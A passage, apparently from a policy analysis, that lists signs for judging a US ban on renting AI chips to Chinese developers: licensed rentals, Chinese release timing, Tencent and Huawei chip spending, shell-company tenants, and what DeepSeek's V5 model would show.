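- **Licences after 17 February.** If BIS approves some supervised rentals, and a provider then catches and cuts off a tenant that breaks the terms, that would be the first real evidence for Egan and Heim's approach. If tenants misuse licensed compute and nobody notices for months, their critics will have the better of the argument.
- **Chinese release dates.** Delays like the one Moonshot warned of would show that rented chips had mattered a great deal, as supporters of the ban say. The comparison should be with American developers over the same months, because Chinese companies were short of compute before the rule. If Chinese releases stay on schedule, the ban will have given up leverage for little.
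- **Total spending as well as Huawei's sales.** Suppose Tencent cuts 15 billion yuan from its Nvidia budget and spends 5 billion more on Chinese chips. The ban would have reduced its compute more than it helped Huawei. If Chinese purchases rise by almost as much as Nvidia's sales fall, and the new chips work well, Huang's warning will look more accurate.
- **Hidden tenants.** Investigators may find Chinese developers renting through European shell companies, or B300s from Malaysian data centres turning up in Shenzhen. A few cases would prove little. A large number would mean that the rule had replaced tenants whom providers could identify with users whom nobody was watching.

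DeepSeek's V5 may settle less of the debate over the ban than people hope. If the model is good and DeepSeek trained it mainly on Huawei chips, opponents of the ban can say that the United States gave up its leverage for nothing. Supporters can reply that DeepSeek chose Huawei while it could still rent chips from Nvidia's customers, so the leverage was already disappearing. A failed V5 would be easier to interpret, because it would suggest that Chinese developers still needed the chips they had been renting.
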